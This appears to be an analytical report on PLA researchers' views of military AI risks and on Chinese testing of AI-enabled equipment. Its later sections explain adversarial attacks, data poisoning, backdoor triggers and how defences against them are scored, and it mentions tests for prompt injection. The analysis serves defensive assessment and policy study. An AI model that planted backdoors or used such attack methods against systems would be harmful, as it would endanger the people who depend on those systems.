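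The researchers' remedies include more varied exercises, algorithms that learn from small samples, and synthetic data. Synthetic data can fill gaps cheaply, but a model trained on it learns whatever the data's creators assumed about the enemy. American testers who rely on simulated trials have the same problem.

### Errors that look right

Generative AI became a larger concern after the period that Bresnick studied. *Artificial Eyes* (Haver, 2025), a report for the security company Recorded Future, describes how researchers at the PLA's Academy of Military Sciences viewed its use in intelligence work. In 2023, one group expected it to help analysts with unfamiliar technical subjects and to check their conclusions for bias. The group also warned of "unprecedented uncontrollability" and listed leaked data, algorithmic black boxes and biased values among the risks. It recommended introducing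 the technology gradually, evaluating it afterwards, and developing ways to trace and verify its output.

In June 2024, academy researchers and civilian colleagues concluded that existing language models hallucinated too badly to be used directly for analysing public sources. But they adapted a model from the American company Meta for military work.

Sun Bolin, a major general and researcher at the Academy of Military Sciences, mainly blames hallucination on the uneven quality of the internet, from which models draw their answers. He describes hallucinations as answers that seem reasonable but conflict with the question, known facts or reality, or that nobody can verify. His article, *Artificial intelligence technology, a powerful weapon for strengthening the military* (2026), appeared in a Chinese automation journal and is written for a general technical audience.

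That explanation is incomplete, because a language model trained only on accurate documents could still produce a made-up figure for the strength of an enemy brigade. The model generates likely continuations of a text and does not automatically check them against the world. Cleaning the training data will probably reduce such errors, but an army will still need people or other software to check the answers.

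Wang and colleagues report another worry from PLA news articles, that algorithms might enclose their users in "information cocoons". The term describes a loop in which software shows people more of what it already ranks highly. Suppose an enemy force could be in either of two valleys. The software rates the northern one as more likely and recommends sending every drone there. The drones find a few vehicles, so the software raises its estimate for that valley, and the next patrols go there too. Because no drones search the southern valley, the software never receives the evidence that would correct its estimate.

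An ordinary accuracy test could miss this fault, because every report from the northern valley may be true. Testers would have to hide a force in the southern valley during an exercise and measure how long the headquarters takes to find it.

Chinese scholars also fear errors that no human would make, since officers may overlook mistakes they find hard to imagine. TaxiNet made such an error because of its own aircraft's shadow.

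### The officer at the screen

A June 2025 *PLA Daily* article, cited by Wang and colleagues, argued that the skill of the people using AI matters more than the quality of the system, just as a skilled violinist matters more than a fine violin. A 2020 CSET survey of 58 articles from 2016 to 2020 had already listed service members' limited technical literacy among the obstacles to Chinese military AI.

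AI literacy here means knowing what to ask a system, where it is likely to fail and when to overrule it. Liu Kui, of the Nanjing Army Command College, argues that a model cannot be held responsible for its actions, so its users must understand its limits and establish clear accountability.

The PLA has a particular reason to worry because its officers often struggle with five tasks, which it calls the "five incapables": judging a situation independently, understanding what higher commanders want, making operational decisions, deploying forces and handling the unexpected. An officer who is weak at independent judgement gains most from software that proposes a decision, but is also least able to notice a bad proposal.

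Some of the Chinese researchers Bresnick cites fear over-reliance on AI, while others expect soldiers to use systems badly, or not at all, if they do not trust them. A training course that only encouraged trust would make over-reliance worse.

PLA researchers propose standard AI courses, a library of teaching cases on working with machines, and career incentives for people with the right skills. One article suggests temporarily transferring personnel to large civilian construction projects that use AI, so they gain practical experience. Other researchers instead want the software to adapt its recommendations to the user's background and field, the stage of the decision, and the level of uncertainty.

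Showing uncertainty clearly would probably help. Adapting advice to the individual officer is riskier, because two commanders might get different options given the same facts, and testers would have to check the advice for each kind of user.

### Which harms do the authors have in mind?

Sorting the worries by the harm that the articles describe gives a rough picture of their purposes. Several serve more than one purpose.

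| Worry | Harm that the authors describe | Main purposes |
|---|---|---|
| Explainability | Commanders distrust advice; nuclear systems make errors that nobody understands | Combat reliability, strategic risk |
| Controllability | People lose control, which leads to escalation or danger to society | Strategic risk, system safety |
| Reliability | Weapons perform uncertainly; great powers go to war | Combat reliability, strategic risk |
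| Robustness | Systems fail in new conditions or when deceived | Combat reliability |
| Predictability | Accidents and mistakes | System safety |
| Bias | Misjudgements and false alarms | Strategic risk, combat reliability |
| Hallucination | Headquarters act on invented intelligence | Combat reliability |
| Information cocoons | Commanders miss intelligence and options | Combat reliability |
| Poor AI literacy | Officers misuse systems or follow bad advice | Combat reliability, system safety |

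Nobody in this table has protecting civilians as their main purpose. Bresnick's summary says that Chinese experts worry about civilian deaths and attacks on friendly forces, but the body of his survey has little detail on either. It cites an article on strategic stability that argues AI cannot make value judgements or tell combatants from non-combatants. It also reports concern about distinguishing military from civilian ships in crowded waters. Making that distinction matters for hitting the right ship as well as for the safety of civilian crews.

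This limited record is weak evidence that the researchers are indifferent to civilian deaths, because an engineer writing about missile guidance has little reason to discuss civilians. But Bresnick has less evidence for his finding about civilian deaths than for his findings about explainability or robustness.

The examples also come from fewer articles than they seem to. Bresnick lists 20 examples under his six headings, and his endnotes cite one or both of the same two articles for nine of them, sometimes alongside others. One article is about arms control for autonomous weapons. The other, by Zeng Zilin, is about the American military's adoption of AI, so some of the worries may be Chinese summaries of American ones.

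Zeng's article can also be read as indirect criticism of the PLA. Criticising the PLA openly is risky, so writing about the Americans may be a safer way to raise a problem that the PLA shares. The two readings are compatible, and either way the article is poor evidence about any specific Chinese system.

### Why do the surveys disagree about escalation?

The scholars Bresnick studied mostly feared that AI would encourage pre-emptive strikes and arms races and make escalation harder to control. Wang and colleagues found little in the later articles about escalation, AI systems acting outside human control, or the spread of weapons of mass destruction. Differences in sampling could explain this difference, but it would be alarming if Chinese military researchers really stopped worrying about escalation between 2022 and 2024.

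That effect can be large. In a hypothetical library of 10,000 Chinese articles on military AI, 200 are about strategy and 9,800 are about engineering. Escalation is discussed in 60% of the strategy articles and 1% of the engineering articles. Two researchers could describe their samples correctly and still report very different results. One whose search returns 50 articles of each kind will find escalation in about 30 of the 100. One who reads 100 engineering articles can expect to find it in one, and has a 37% chance of not finding it at all.

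The real samples differ in much the same way. Six of Bresnick's seven keyword pairs concerned deterrence, nuclear weapons or strategic stability, although the seventh, "weapon" with "artificial intelligence", was broad enough to bring in many technical papers. His endnotes show that much of the worry about escalation comes from journals on international affairs, such as *Foreign Affairs Review*, *International Forum* and the *Journal of International Security Studies*. None of these is among RAND's 16 journals, which are mostly technical and include *Acta Armamentarii*, *Control Theory and Applications* and *Tactical Missile Technology*. Many of the articles that Wang and colleagues cite from such journals are about keeping drones in formation or recognising radar signals, which engineers in any country could write about without mentioning escalation.

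The kind of journal may influence which AI risks an author discusses more than the author's employer does. Bresnick says PLA affiliates wrote an article in *Foreign Affairs Review*, which seems to be the same one he cites for warnings about lost control and inadvertent escalation. PLA authors may therefore write about escalation for foreign policy readers and about algorithms for engineers.

Still, the list of journals cannot explain everything. *Command Information Systems and Technology* is on RAND's list, and in 2022 it published one of the warnings Bresnick cites about AI in nuclear command and early warning, in an article on American and Russian nuclear forces. The journal may have dropped the subject since then, or the RAND team may not have picked up later articles like it. Wang and colleagues set out to study how the PLA uses AI for logistics and for kill chains, the steps from finding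 a target to striking it. Reading only abstracts would also miss some warnings, because authors often leave caveats for the end of an article.

RAND's material contains some strategic worries, mostly about the United States. In *PLA Daily* in 2024, Shi Haiming of the National University of Defense Technology and his co-authors warned that autonomous weapons could start an arms race and would make it easier for a "hegemonic country" to intervene abroad. In February 2025, a PLA social-media account condemned Google for loosening its restrictions on military AI. CSET's survey of 2016 to 2020 found similar fears that American AI could overwhelm China's air defences or shorten its time to respond to an attack.

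Those fears are about an enemy's AI working well. Assurance instead addresses the danger that a country's own AI will fail and cause unwanted escalation. Many of the writers Bresnick cites describe this danger in general terms, for all militaries. An article that blames only American weapons gives Chinese engineers no reason to test their own more carefully.

Wang and colleagues offer three possible reasons for the silence they found. PLA researchers may not be interested in these risks or may not appreciate them, they may discuss them only in classified or internal journals, or the PLA may leave them to civilian experts. Bresnick's endnotes cite foreign-policy journals, which fits the idea that civilians did much of this work, at least until 2022. Published evidence cannot show whether PLA researchers discuss the risks in internal journals.

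Sampling probably explains most of the disagreement. To find out whether opinion also changed, someone would have to repeat Bresnick's search on articles from 2024 and 2025 and count the results.

### Human control and the laws of war

Few of the 59 articles in Bresnick's sample concern law. Two discuss "meaningful human control", the phrase diplomats and campaigners use for the principle that people must direct autonomous weapons. Others cover crimes committed with AI weapons and how the law of war should regulate such weapons. Most of these legal articles appeared in law or general academic journals. One, on the law and policy of arms control, appeared in *National Defense Technology*, which supplied nine articles in the sample, more than any other journal.

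The lawyers often make the same complaints as the engineers. Both articles on meaningful human control criticise machine learning as hard to explain or predict. The lawyers see this as a problem of responsibility as well as performance, because an operator who cannot foresee what a weapon will do has little real control over it, even with a stop button.

Sun's 2026 article mentions law and ethics only briefly. He notes that using AI for "automated killing" could raise ethical and legal problems, and he wants AI development to respect law and morality. Elsewhere he describes future machines that perceive, decide and strike on their own and adjust their tactics as the battle changes, but he does not say who would supervise them. He also recommends simulating war plans to reduce risk, but the losses he wants to reduce are his own side's.

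Sun also writes that people still come first in the age of AI, explaining that they are the main factor in bringing out its power. As in the remark about the violin, he is concerned with skilled users. An English-speaking reader might take the phrase as support for human control, but Sun does not address here whether a person must approve a strike.

One article by an officer of a retired generation (Sun was born in 1936) cannot represent the PLA, but it shows that an author from its leading research academy can acknowledge the legal problem in a sentence without discussing it further.

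### Politically reliable AI

Wang and colleagues found no PLA journal article or report specifically about developing "politically reliable" AI, meaning AI that follows the Party's ideology, even though the PLA serves the Party. In the same period, civilian authorities introduced several rules on AI-generated content, including penalties for output that defames the PLA.

The RAND team suggests the PLA may assume that any AI it uses already meets political requirements. The team adds that nobody has yet checked whether that assumption is valid or workable.

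The assumption looks doubtful for some models PLA researchers chose. The Academy of Military Sciences adapted one of Meta's Llama models, and Haver found a patent application from the National University of Defense Technology that also uses Llama. Meta did not train these models to follow the Chinese Communist Party, so a PLA team that wanted a politically reliable version would have had to make the changes itself. The RAND explanation is more plausible for models from Chinese companies such as DeepSeek, whose models Haver thinks the PLA adopted quickly in early 2025.

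The RAND team's choice of sources may matter here too. Staff in the PLA's political-work departments may discuss ideology in publications other than journals on missiles and control theory. Outside the PLA, researchers at a Chinese police university warned in 2024 that ChatGPT could carry "Western capitalist values" into intelligence work and weaken the party's ideological leadership of it.

Political reliability can conflict with combat reliability. Haver warns that intelligence analysts who use ideologically aligned models risk becoming less objective. For example, if a planner asked whether a city's people would resist a landing force, a model trained to repeat the official view that they would welcome it could mislead the planner and contribute to a military disaster. Testers could check for this problem by asking questions whose true answers are politically unwelcome, although officers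 might hesitate to write such questions or mark the answers.

Hegseth's ban on ideological "tuning" would create a related problem for American testers if officials began treating unwelcome answers as biased.

### Does China care less about trustworthy AI?

Bresnick did his survey partly because he kept hearing that China cares less than the United States about AI risks. The worry, as he described it to McBrien, was that a military trying to catch up would test its systems less thoroughly. He asked people in government and industry why they believed this, and nobody gave him a legitimate citation to an official Chinese document or authoritative scholarship. His report also cites the final report of the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a federal advisory body, as an example of the American discussion he disputes.

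Bresnick writes that many Chinese experts doubt whether current AI is fit for military use. Most of those who discuss its shortcomings question whether anyone can yet use it responsibly and effectively. He considers these doubts largely in line with those of the US Department of Defense.

These researchers' concerns are weaker evidence against the claim that the PLA will accept more risk. Bresnick himself says their influence is unclear, and they mostly want the PLA to go ahead with AI. They call it a "double-edged sword" but see it as China's best chance of defeating a stronger opponent. Bresnick identifies at least one author who explicitly urges caution in applying it. In CSET's earlier survey, Chinese authors tended to overestimate American military AI and often used the perceived gap as a reason to invest faster.

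Governments can also ignore what their experts write. Bresnick told McBrien he found it believable that Chinese officials play down AI risks in talks with the United States, perhaps because they do not want to restrict themselves while trying to catch up.

Fear of falling behind pushes the Pentagon in the same direction. Hegseth has written that moving too slowly is riskier than imperfect alignment, and his department treats testing as a possible barrier. But his memorandum is official policy, while the Chinese writers Bresnick studied are mostly researchers. Comparing the two would make China look more careful, while comparing the National Academies committee with PLA generals who promise "instant kills" would favor the United States. A fair comparison would match officials with officials and engineers with engineers, which Bresnick did not attempt.

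How the PLA treats systems that perform badly in trials would be better evidence than what its researchers write. Many of the researchers Bresnick cites doubt that the PLA yet has the test methods and standards to identify such systems.

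## How does the PLA test AI-enabled equipment?

China's armed forces have a general regulation on testing equipment but no publicly known counterpart to the American manual on AI. Xi Jinping signed the regulation as chairman of the Central Military Commission (CMC), the Party body that commands the PLA, and it took effect on 10 February 2022. According to CGTN's *Xi signs order to promulgate regulations on military equipment experiment, assessment* (2022), its 56 articles cover the tasks, contents and management of testing and are the "fundamental rule" for that work. Grevatt (2022), writing for the defence publisher Janes, says the regulation aims to improve technologies and systems that China develops itself. Neither account mentions AI, and the regulation's full text does not appear to be public.

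Chinese specialists usually divide testing into three stages. Performance testing (性能试验) checks equipment against its technical requirements, much as American developmental testing does. In operational testing (作战试验), troops use the equipment in conditions close to combat. In-service assessment (在役考核) continues after units have received it, which makes it the natural stage for detecting drift in an AI model's performance. Nothing public shows how units would detect drift, or whether a retrained model has to go back to an earlier stage.

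The Chinese definition of operational testing is close to the American one. *Development of foreign electronic warfare equipment operational test and the enlightenment* (Wang Zhi, PLA Unit 91776, 2019) defines it as assessing how effective and suitable equipment is for its combat missions, in near-real battlefield conditions and against opposition. This definition covers combat reliability but does not separately address harm to bystanders.

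Most of Wang Zhi's article describes American practice with admiration, especially the rule that testers be independent of the people who develop, buy and use the equipment. Wang Zhi wrote that China was in a "key period" of reform and needed clearer duties for each test body, more complete rules, better test ranges with mock enemy forces, and certified testers. The 2022 regulation covers management, so it may have settled each body's duties. Outsiders still can't tell whether a PLA tester can fail a weapon that its buyer wants. The Pentagon office that Wang Zhi presented as a model has since lost much of its staff.

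### Military standards that stop short of AI

The national military standards, known as GJB, rank below the regulations. GJB 3677B-2023, for example, sets out how military representatives, the officers who oversee suppliers, inspect new and repaired equipment before the PLA accepts it. A bureau of the CMC's Equipment Development Department proposed the standard, and the Army's representative bureau in Chongqing drafted it.

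This kind of inspection works better for hardware than for learned software. Suppose the PLA orders 500 drones and its representatives examine 50. If three have loose propellers, some of the other 450 probably do too. But all 500 carry the same target recogniser, so checking it on 50 drones reveals no more than checking it on one. If the recogniser mistakes ambulances for troop carriers, every drone has the fault, and all of them will pass unless the product specification limits that error.

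GJB 5000B is more relevant because it covers software. It grades how well an organisation manages software development, testing and maintenance. *Exploration of the Development Trend of Software Support in Intelligent Weapon Systems* (Chen Yiling, Chen Qin, Cui Hao et al., 2025) reports that thousands of Chinese defence firms hold certificates under the standard. It credits the standard with 20% fewer software defects and 30% shorter development, but does not explain how these figures were measured. A certificate is weak evidence of any particular model's quality, because a firm could follow every procedure and still train an image-recognition model only on pictures taken in summer.

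The same article criticizes the PLA for issuing no standards or handbooks for software support, the work of keeping software running properly after delivery. For AI, this would include retraining and checking for drift.

No GJB specifically on testing AI appears to be public. China restricts access to many military standards, so the lack of a public one is weaker evidence that none exists than it would be in the United States. But Xu Chenhua, a Chinese specialist whom Bresnick cites, wrote in 2020 that standards for intelligent weapons were still at an early stage, and proposed a framework for them.

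In 2025 Xi signed revised rules on military equipment research, which took effect on 1 March, but they probably aren't relevant to safety. Xinhua's *Xi signs order to promulgate revised regulations on military equipment research* (2025) lists their subjects, which include quality control, acceptance procedures, and "safety and confidentiality". The last of these looks like a translation of 安全保密, a stock phrase for protecting secrets. If so, 安全 here means security against leaks rather than protection from accidents.

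### What Chinese specialists find wrong with the tests

The specialists in Bresnick's survey generally agree that testing is essential for trusting intelligent weapons, and they give several reasons for doubting China's tests. Niu Yifeng and Wang Chang argue that nobody can fully evaluate an autonomous weapon, because future wars are too complex and uncertain for testers to try every scenario. They add that the trials may be dangerous. Their article is about arms control, so these points are at least as much arguments for limiting such weapons as for testing them better.

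Other specialists complain that trials cost too much, but Xue Ying and Fang Chao raise a less familiar difficulty: how to evaluate a system's intelligence. They think people will not trust a system whose level of intelligence nobody can verify. Under the American manual, testers avoid this problem by judging whether the crew and the machine together complete the mission. By that standard, a drone that follows a fixed route and finds its target is better than one that replans cleverly and fails to find it, though a tester who grades intelligence might rank them the other way round.

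The lack of standards causes problems before testing starts. Guo Yongjin and Ju Hongbin write that uncrewed vessels are developed in "scattered and chaotic conditions". If each supplier picks its own test pictures, a model that scores 95% for one firm may be worse than a model that scores 90% for another. Ning Liyue and Hu Shiyou therefore want standard datasets for evaluating AI-enabled missiles. These would make scores comparable, but suppliers would soon tune their models to any dataset they could see. The American manual addresses this by requiring testers to withhold one dataset from developers. Bresnick does not report whether the Chinese proposal includes such a rule.

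Several specialists want more tests at more levels. Wang Canghong and Hu Caishuang argue that everyone involved, from device makers and network suppliers to the final users, should test their own products rigorously before anyone connects them. A drone would go through trials alone and then again as part of a swarm. Both steps are necessary, as an invented case shows:

1. A recogniser passes its own test, finding 95% of military vehicles in sharp pictures.
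2. A radio link passes its own test by delivering pictures on time even under jamming, which it does by compressing them heavily.
3. Connected to the link, the recogniser receives blurred pictures whenever the enemy jams, and finds 40%.

Neither supplier has broken its specification, and only a test of the two together reveals the fault.

Some specialists also want test standards for drone swarms, human-machine teams and brain-computer interfaces. Others want dedicated test sites for uncrewed equipment and rules for simulating algorithms and weapons. Bresnick found that the articles discuss how to build a test system in more detail than they discuss the present system's faults. Specialists may have been wary of criticising the PLA, or the field may have been too new to have many failures to report.

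### A standard for being testable

On 20 November 2025, the Chinese Institute of Command and Control, a learned society, published one response to the shortage of standards, *Technical Requirements for Testability of Complex Intelligent Systems* (T/CICC 35019-2025). The T marks it as a group standard (团体标准), which associations issue and organisations may choose whether to adopt. It would bind a supplier only if a contract or regulation required it.

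The standard's scope covers complex intelligent systems in general and does not mention military use. It builds on civilian standards, and takes its definition of privacy, a person's control over health-related information, from a standard for health devices. However, its drafters included Beihang University, which specialises in aerospace, and bodies belonging to China's state shipbuilding, ordnance and defence-electronics groups. No PLA unit is listed among them. The standard is probably best seen as one that defence engineers helped write and could use, but there is no sign yet that the PLA requires it.

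Testability is the degree to which testers can examine a system effectively, sufficiently and repeatably with the resources they have. It is a quality of the system, like ease of repair. A target-recognition system that misses half the tanks could still have excellent testability if its engineers can quickly detect the misses and find out why they happen.

The standard divides a system into five layers, namely data, model, application, running environment and the whole integrated system. It then scores nine qualities: observability, controllability, decomposability, isolability, reproducibility, diagnosability, coverage, automation and the testability of the data. Most of the scores are simple shares, and a perfect share can leave a lot open:

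| Quality | One of its measures | What 100% leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Observability | Share of key input features that engineers monitor for drift | Whether anyone acts on the alarm |
| Observability | Share of repeated runs in which the same input gets the same explanation | Whether the explanation is right |
| Controllability | Share of components whose random numbers testers can fix | How the system behaves when nobody fixes them |
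| Diagnosability | Share of faults that engineers trace to the right cause | How many faults there are |
| Coverage | Share of planned key scenarios that testers ran | Which scenarios the plan left out |
| Coverage | Share of planned attacks that testers carried out | Whether the system withstood them |

In this standard, controllability (可控性) means that testers can set the inputs and conditions of an experiment and repeat them. The Tsinghua glossary uses the word in the sense familiar from debates about human control, to mean that people can supervise, interrupt or end what a system does. An autonomous weapon that nobody could recall might therefore still score well on controllability as the standard defines it.

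Experts give each quality a weight, which can differ from system to system, and the weighted scores add up to an index between 0 and 1. An index of 0.90 or more earns grade A, and anything below 0.60 earns E. This average can hide a serious gap. If all nine qualities have equal weight and a system scores 1.0 on eight of them but 0.5 on coverage, its index is 8.5 / 9, or 0.94, which earns an A. The standard describes grade A as covering all key scenarios and fault types, which this system clearly does not. A minimum score for each quality would solve the problem.

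The scores also depend on a comparison that the standard leaves vague. Before averaging, assessors rescale each measure between a minimum and a maximum:

> rescaled score = (value − minimum) / (maximum − minimum)

If those limits are 0% and 100%, a system that covers 90% of its key scenarios scores 0.90. If they are the worst and best results in a group of similar systems that cover 90%, 95% and 99%, the same system scores 0, so two honest assessors who choose different limits could give it very different grades.

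At least one formula is clearly wrong. The "probability of contaminating test data" is calculated as the number of tests in which the system kept live operational data out, divided by the total number of tests, so a flawless system would have a contamination probability of 100%. The error suggests that few people had applied the formulas before publication.

The standard covers generative AI and reinforcement learning, which the American manual leaves out. It lists 28 kinds of test, including checks for invented facts, instructions hidden in a chatbot's input, and learned behaviour that breaks safety limits. It also includes repeating tests after engineers compress a model to fit a smaller processor. For each kind of test, it mainly names techniques, so testers would have to look elsewhere for procedures and pass marks.

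It also requires testers to cover minority groups and rare cases systematically, and it defines bias as an unjustified difference between protected groups. These provisions concern users, but applied to a target recogniser, the coverage requirement would lead testers to check minibuses separately from cars. Neither the scope nor the nine qualities refer to combat or to civilians in war.

### Trials on a computer

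Simulation is the main Chinese remedy for trials that are expensive, dangerous or too few. In *Digital equipment testing in the context of IT-based warfare*, Zhong Yue, Zhang Zhuanghe and Wu Jiaji (2024), of PLA Unit 63966, describe moving a tank's operational test onto a digital platform. They analysed the tank's combat tasks, split the test into smaller systems, and built digital models of the terrain, the surroundings and the other things the test needed. Running the test then produced the performance figures that testers would use to judge the tank.

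A loop called "model, test, verification" is meant to make the digital tank believable. In a hypothetical case, the simulator predicts that the tank will hit 78% of targets at a certain range, but in a live trial it hits 12 out of 20 (60%). If the simulator were right, a result that bad would occur only about one time in 20, so the engineers look for a cause and find that the simulator left out the dust from the tank's own gun. Adding the dust lowers the prediction to 62%. The engineers then need a fresh set of live shots to test the corrected model, because the first 20 helped to shape it and would naturally agree with it.

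Zhong and his co-authors report that digital trials are faster, cheaper and easier to run than trials with real equipment. The accuracy of the results depends on how closely the digital tank matches the real one, but their abstract contains no figure for that.

Their method only partly carries over to equipment with learned software. The tank's gun obeys known physics, and engineers can list most of what affects it, but nobody has such a list for a neural network that processes images. The plane's own shadow misled TaxiNet, for example. TaxiNet would have scored much better in a simulator that did not draw shadows, and the testers could not have told from the result that anything was wrong.

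Chen Yiling and colleagues favour testing military software with digital twins, virtual models that stay in step with a real piece of equipment. They write that live tests are short of space, money and safe conditions, so some faults appear only in combat. But they also write that most Chinese equipment does not yet have a complete twin and that existing twins mostly copy the hardware. In their example, the twin of a ship's combat system reproduces how the machinery is running but not the logic of the fire-control software. A twin like this leaves out the software, which is the part of AI-enabled equipment that most needs testing.

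Simulators can also test AI that advises commanders. The National University of Defense Technology reportedly tested an AI "digital chief of staff", built on a large language model and live tactical maps, against five PLA officers in a simulated amphibious landing. The Libyan news site Ean Libya reports in Arabic that the system made decisions 43% faster than officers with up to 12 years' experience and stayed more than 90% accurate under heavy jamming. These claims come second-hand from the system's developers, who also say it is already in use at battalion level.

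Even if the figures are right, they measure only a narrow part of the system's performance. Machines can be expected to decide faster than people. Accuracy in a simulated landing means agreement with the answer its designers considered correct, and China has no recent landing under fire to check the designers' judgement against. A useful trial would also record whether officers using the system noticed its mistakes, because the PLA worries that many of its officers judge situations poorly on their own.

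### What PLA buyers ask for

Purchasing documents show which qualities the PLA is willing to ask for in writing. Probasco and colleagues collected more than 9,000 purchasing requests related to AI and read a large share of those on command, intelligence and targeting. The requests are no longer online and the study does not identify individual ones, so other researchers cannot easily check them.

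The buyers do ask for performance, sometimes in exact numbers:

- Cameras that detect people more than three kilometres away and vehicles more than ten kilometres away.
- Software that follows at least 350 vehicles at once in real time.
- Facial recognition that is up to 97% accurate on a face turned 60 degrees to the side.
- An "erroneous capture rate" below one in ten million.

If the last figure is the rate at which the system wrongly matches two different faces, a supplier would need about 30 million comparisons without an error to support it with 95% confidence. That is feasible, because about 7,750 photographs of different people make 30 million pairs, although pairs that share a face are not fully independent. Even an error rate this low would produce many false matches in a large database. Another request is for storage for five million faces. With that many faces on file, a system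 that wrongly matches one pair in ten million would match about four in ten strangers at the gate to somebody in the database.

The exact figures in these examples are for cameras and surveillance, where test material is easy to obtain. The study quotes no comparable error rate for recognising an enemy ship or tank. Such requirements may exist in classified contracts. The study does not cover major weapons because it found no requests for any.

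The requests also mention reliability, though one that asks for "high reliability" is about a communications network that connects units, not the judgement of an AI model. Probasco and colleagues mention no request for explainability, the weakness that Chinese researchers complain about most in Bresnick's survey. They did not count requests by feature, so a few may exist. Still, a buyer who wanted software to explain every recommendation would have to ask the supplier for this, because it affects how engineers design the software.

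Some requests include testing. One, for a system to detect deepfakes (realistic fake images and videos), called for four detection models and three benchmark datasets. Buying benchmarks is a sensible step towards the common test data that Chinese specialists want, but buying them from the supplier of the models lets that supplier choose the data used to test its own products. The PLA could fix this by adding its own test data and keeping it hidden from the supplier.

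Many PLA procurement requests allow only three to six months from signing the contract to finishing the project, and most budgets are small. Probasco and colleagues think that many of these projects are experiments, and that the PLA expects little from each one. The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI*, which summarises an article by the same three researchers, says the short timelines allow fast and fairly cheap testing. Testing here means finding out whether an idea works at all, so it comes before the formal test stages and cannot replace them.

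Speed helps the PLA find out which prototypes are worth testing further. If it pays ten firms for small prototypes and drops eight after six months, it has spent little and learned which two deserve a proper trial. The risk is that a unit will like a prototype and keep using it. A tool for sorting satellite pictures could go from a six-month experiment into daily use without anyone deciding that it had passed operational testing. The 2022 regulation would help only if it treats such software as equipment. The Pentagon runs the same risk because it aims to field new commercial models within 30 days of their release.

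## How do Chinese military researchers deal with attacks on their own AI?

A model that passes every PLA trial could still fail in war, because an enemy will study it and look for ways to break it. PLA writers often discuss such attacks, mainly as something to use against an opponent's AI. Their work on protecting Chinese AI is harder for outsiders to see.

### Data, algorithms and computing power

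In May 2025, *PLA Daily* divided AI into three targets, namely data, algorithms and computing power. According to Defense One's *To China's war planners, AI is just another thing to deceive*, the newspaper recommended hitting all three at once. A defender can use the same division to decide what to test:

| Part of the system | What an enemy might do | What a tester could check |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Corrupt the training examples, or feed false signals to sensors | Whether each example has a known origin, and whether crews notice decoys |
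| Algorithms | Exploit a model's weak points, or plant a hidden function in it | How often manipulated inputs change the answer |
| Computing power | Strike computing centres and power plants, or swamp processors with noise | How fast answers arrive under heavy load, and what still works without the centre |

Accuracy tests don't detect attacks that overload a computer. If a headquarters computer can analyse 100 pictures a second, and decoys and noise raise the flow from the usual 60 a second to 140, the queue grows by 40 pictures every second. After a minute, 2,400 pictures are waiting, and a new one waits 24 seconds to be analysed. The computer still identifies 95% of pictures correctly, but a missile flying at 300 metres per second covers more than seven kilometres during the delay.

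A smaller model on each drone would keep working if the enemy destroyed the centre. It would also make different mistakes from the large one, so testers would have to assess both.

### The same knowledge for attack and defence

Defense One presents the *PLA Daily* idea as a plan for attacking an opponent's AI. Wang and colleagues cite a *PLA Daily* article by Kang Ruizhi and Li Shengjie of the PLA Army Engineering University as evidence that Chinese researchers fear attacks on their own computing centres and power plants. It comes from the same month and series, and seems to be the same article. Its title refers to "anti-artificial intelligence operations", which supports Defense One's reading. But when officers list ways to break an enemy's AI, they also list what could go wrong with their own.

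The Chinese word 对抗 means confronting or countering, so an article on AI and 对抗 could be about attacking a model, defending one, or both. The word is part of the term for an adversarial example (对抗样本) and of the titles of two journals in the RAND survey, *Communication Countermeasures* (通信对抗) and *Electronic Information Warfare Technology* (电子信息对抗技术).

Defense One cites a 2024 study by PLA researchers that lists data pollution, reversal, backdoor insertion and adversarial attacks as ways to weaken an AI system. DoD Manual 5000.101 requires American testers to try similar attacks on the department's own systems. No publicly known PLA rule requires Chinese testers to do the same.

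The Chinese company RealAI sells RealSafe, a tool that automatically builds test cases meant to fool a model and measures how well the model withstands them. Defense One notes that such products are marketed as defence but also make their users better at attacking models. The article gives no evidence that the PLA has bought RealSafe.

Test results also go out of date sooner when the enemy can learn. A recogniser that fails on one picture in a thousand in testing could fail on nearly every picture once the enemy works out what the failures have in common and gives all its vehicles the same appearance. An assurance case would therefore need to expire when the enemy might have learned the weakness, for example after capturing a drone.

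Chinese and American laboratories that find flaws also have a conflict of interest. A PLA team that discovers a weakness in a widely used open model can tell Chinese engineers to fix it, or keep quiet so that Chinese forces can exploit it in someone else's system. The Academy of Military Sciences has adapted one of Meta's Llama models, so a flaw in Llama could also be in Chinese software.

### Hidden backdoors

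A backdoor is a hidden function that an attacker plants in a model. The model behaves normally until its input contains a particular trigger, and then it gives the answer the attacker chose. Ordinary tests rarely reveal a backdoor. If one natural picture in 100,000 contains the trigger, a test with 10,000 pictures has only about a 10% chance of including such a picture. Even if it did, a single wrong answer would look like an ordinary mistake.

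Backdoors can come from purchased data or from a model that someone else trained, but they can also come from friendly units. In federated learning, each unit trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends only the adjusted settings to a central server, which combines them. This suits a military whose units are not allowed to share secrets. But the server has no access to the units' training data, so one compromised unit could corrupt the shared model.

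*Overview of Backdoor Attacks and Detection in Intelligent Software* (2024), by Xiao Ziqin, Shi Yaqing and colleagues at the PLA Army Engineering University, reviews backdoors from a software engineering perspective. It compares them with other attacks and surveys ways to find them in deep neural networks. Its focus is on stolen data and hijacked software, and its abstract contains nothing specifically about weapons. The paper is evidence that PLA researchers know the existing methods, but it does not test a new defence.

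### A framework for rating defences

*Research on method and architecture for defense assessment of artificial intelligence backdoors*, by Xie, Li and colleagues (2024), aims to provide a common way to compare defences against backdoors, according to its abstract, which mentions no PLA system. Wang and colleagues describe the work more broadly, as a framework developed by scholars from the PLA Army Research Institute for assessing the vulnerability of various PLA AI systems. The paper lists affiliations with Shanghai Jiao Tong University, which is civilian, and PLA Unit 32178, which may belong to the institute.

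Rating defences helps engineers choose how to clean up a model. To help commanders decide which systems to worry about, somebody would have to rate the systems themselves, considering who supplied each model, who could tamper with it and what it controls. A US Army framework from 2024 is closer to this. According to Breaking Defense (2024), it sorts AI systems by risk and puts more layers of controls on the more sensitive ones. Tactical and weapons systems are in the highest category, because an error or security hole there could kill people.

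Xie and colleagues start from a practical problem. Researchers have proposed many defences against backdoors but evaluated them in different ways, which makes the results hard to compare. The framework assesses defences at several levels, including these two:

- At the dataset level, a defence looks for poisoned examples. The framework scores it mainly by accuracy.
- At the model level, the main measure is the attack success rate, which is usually the share of inputs containing the trigger that still produce the attacker's answer.

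Either measure can mislead if testers use it alone. In an invented case, an enemy has poisoned 100 of 10,000 training pictures:

| Invented defence | Score | What the score hides |
|---|---|---|
| Data check that flags nothing | 99% accuracy | All 100 poisoned pictures remain |
| Data check that finds 90 poisoned pictures and wrongly flags 300 clean ones | 96.9% accuracy | Only ten poisoned pictures remain |
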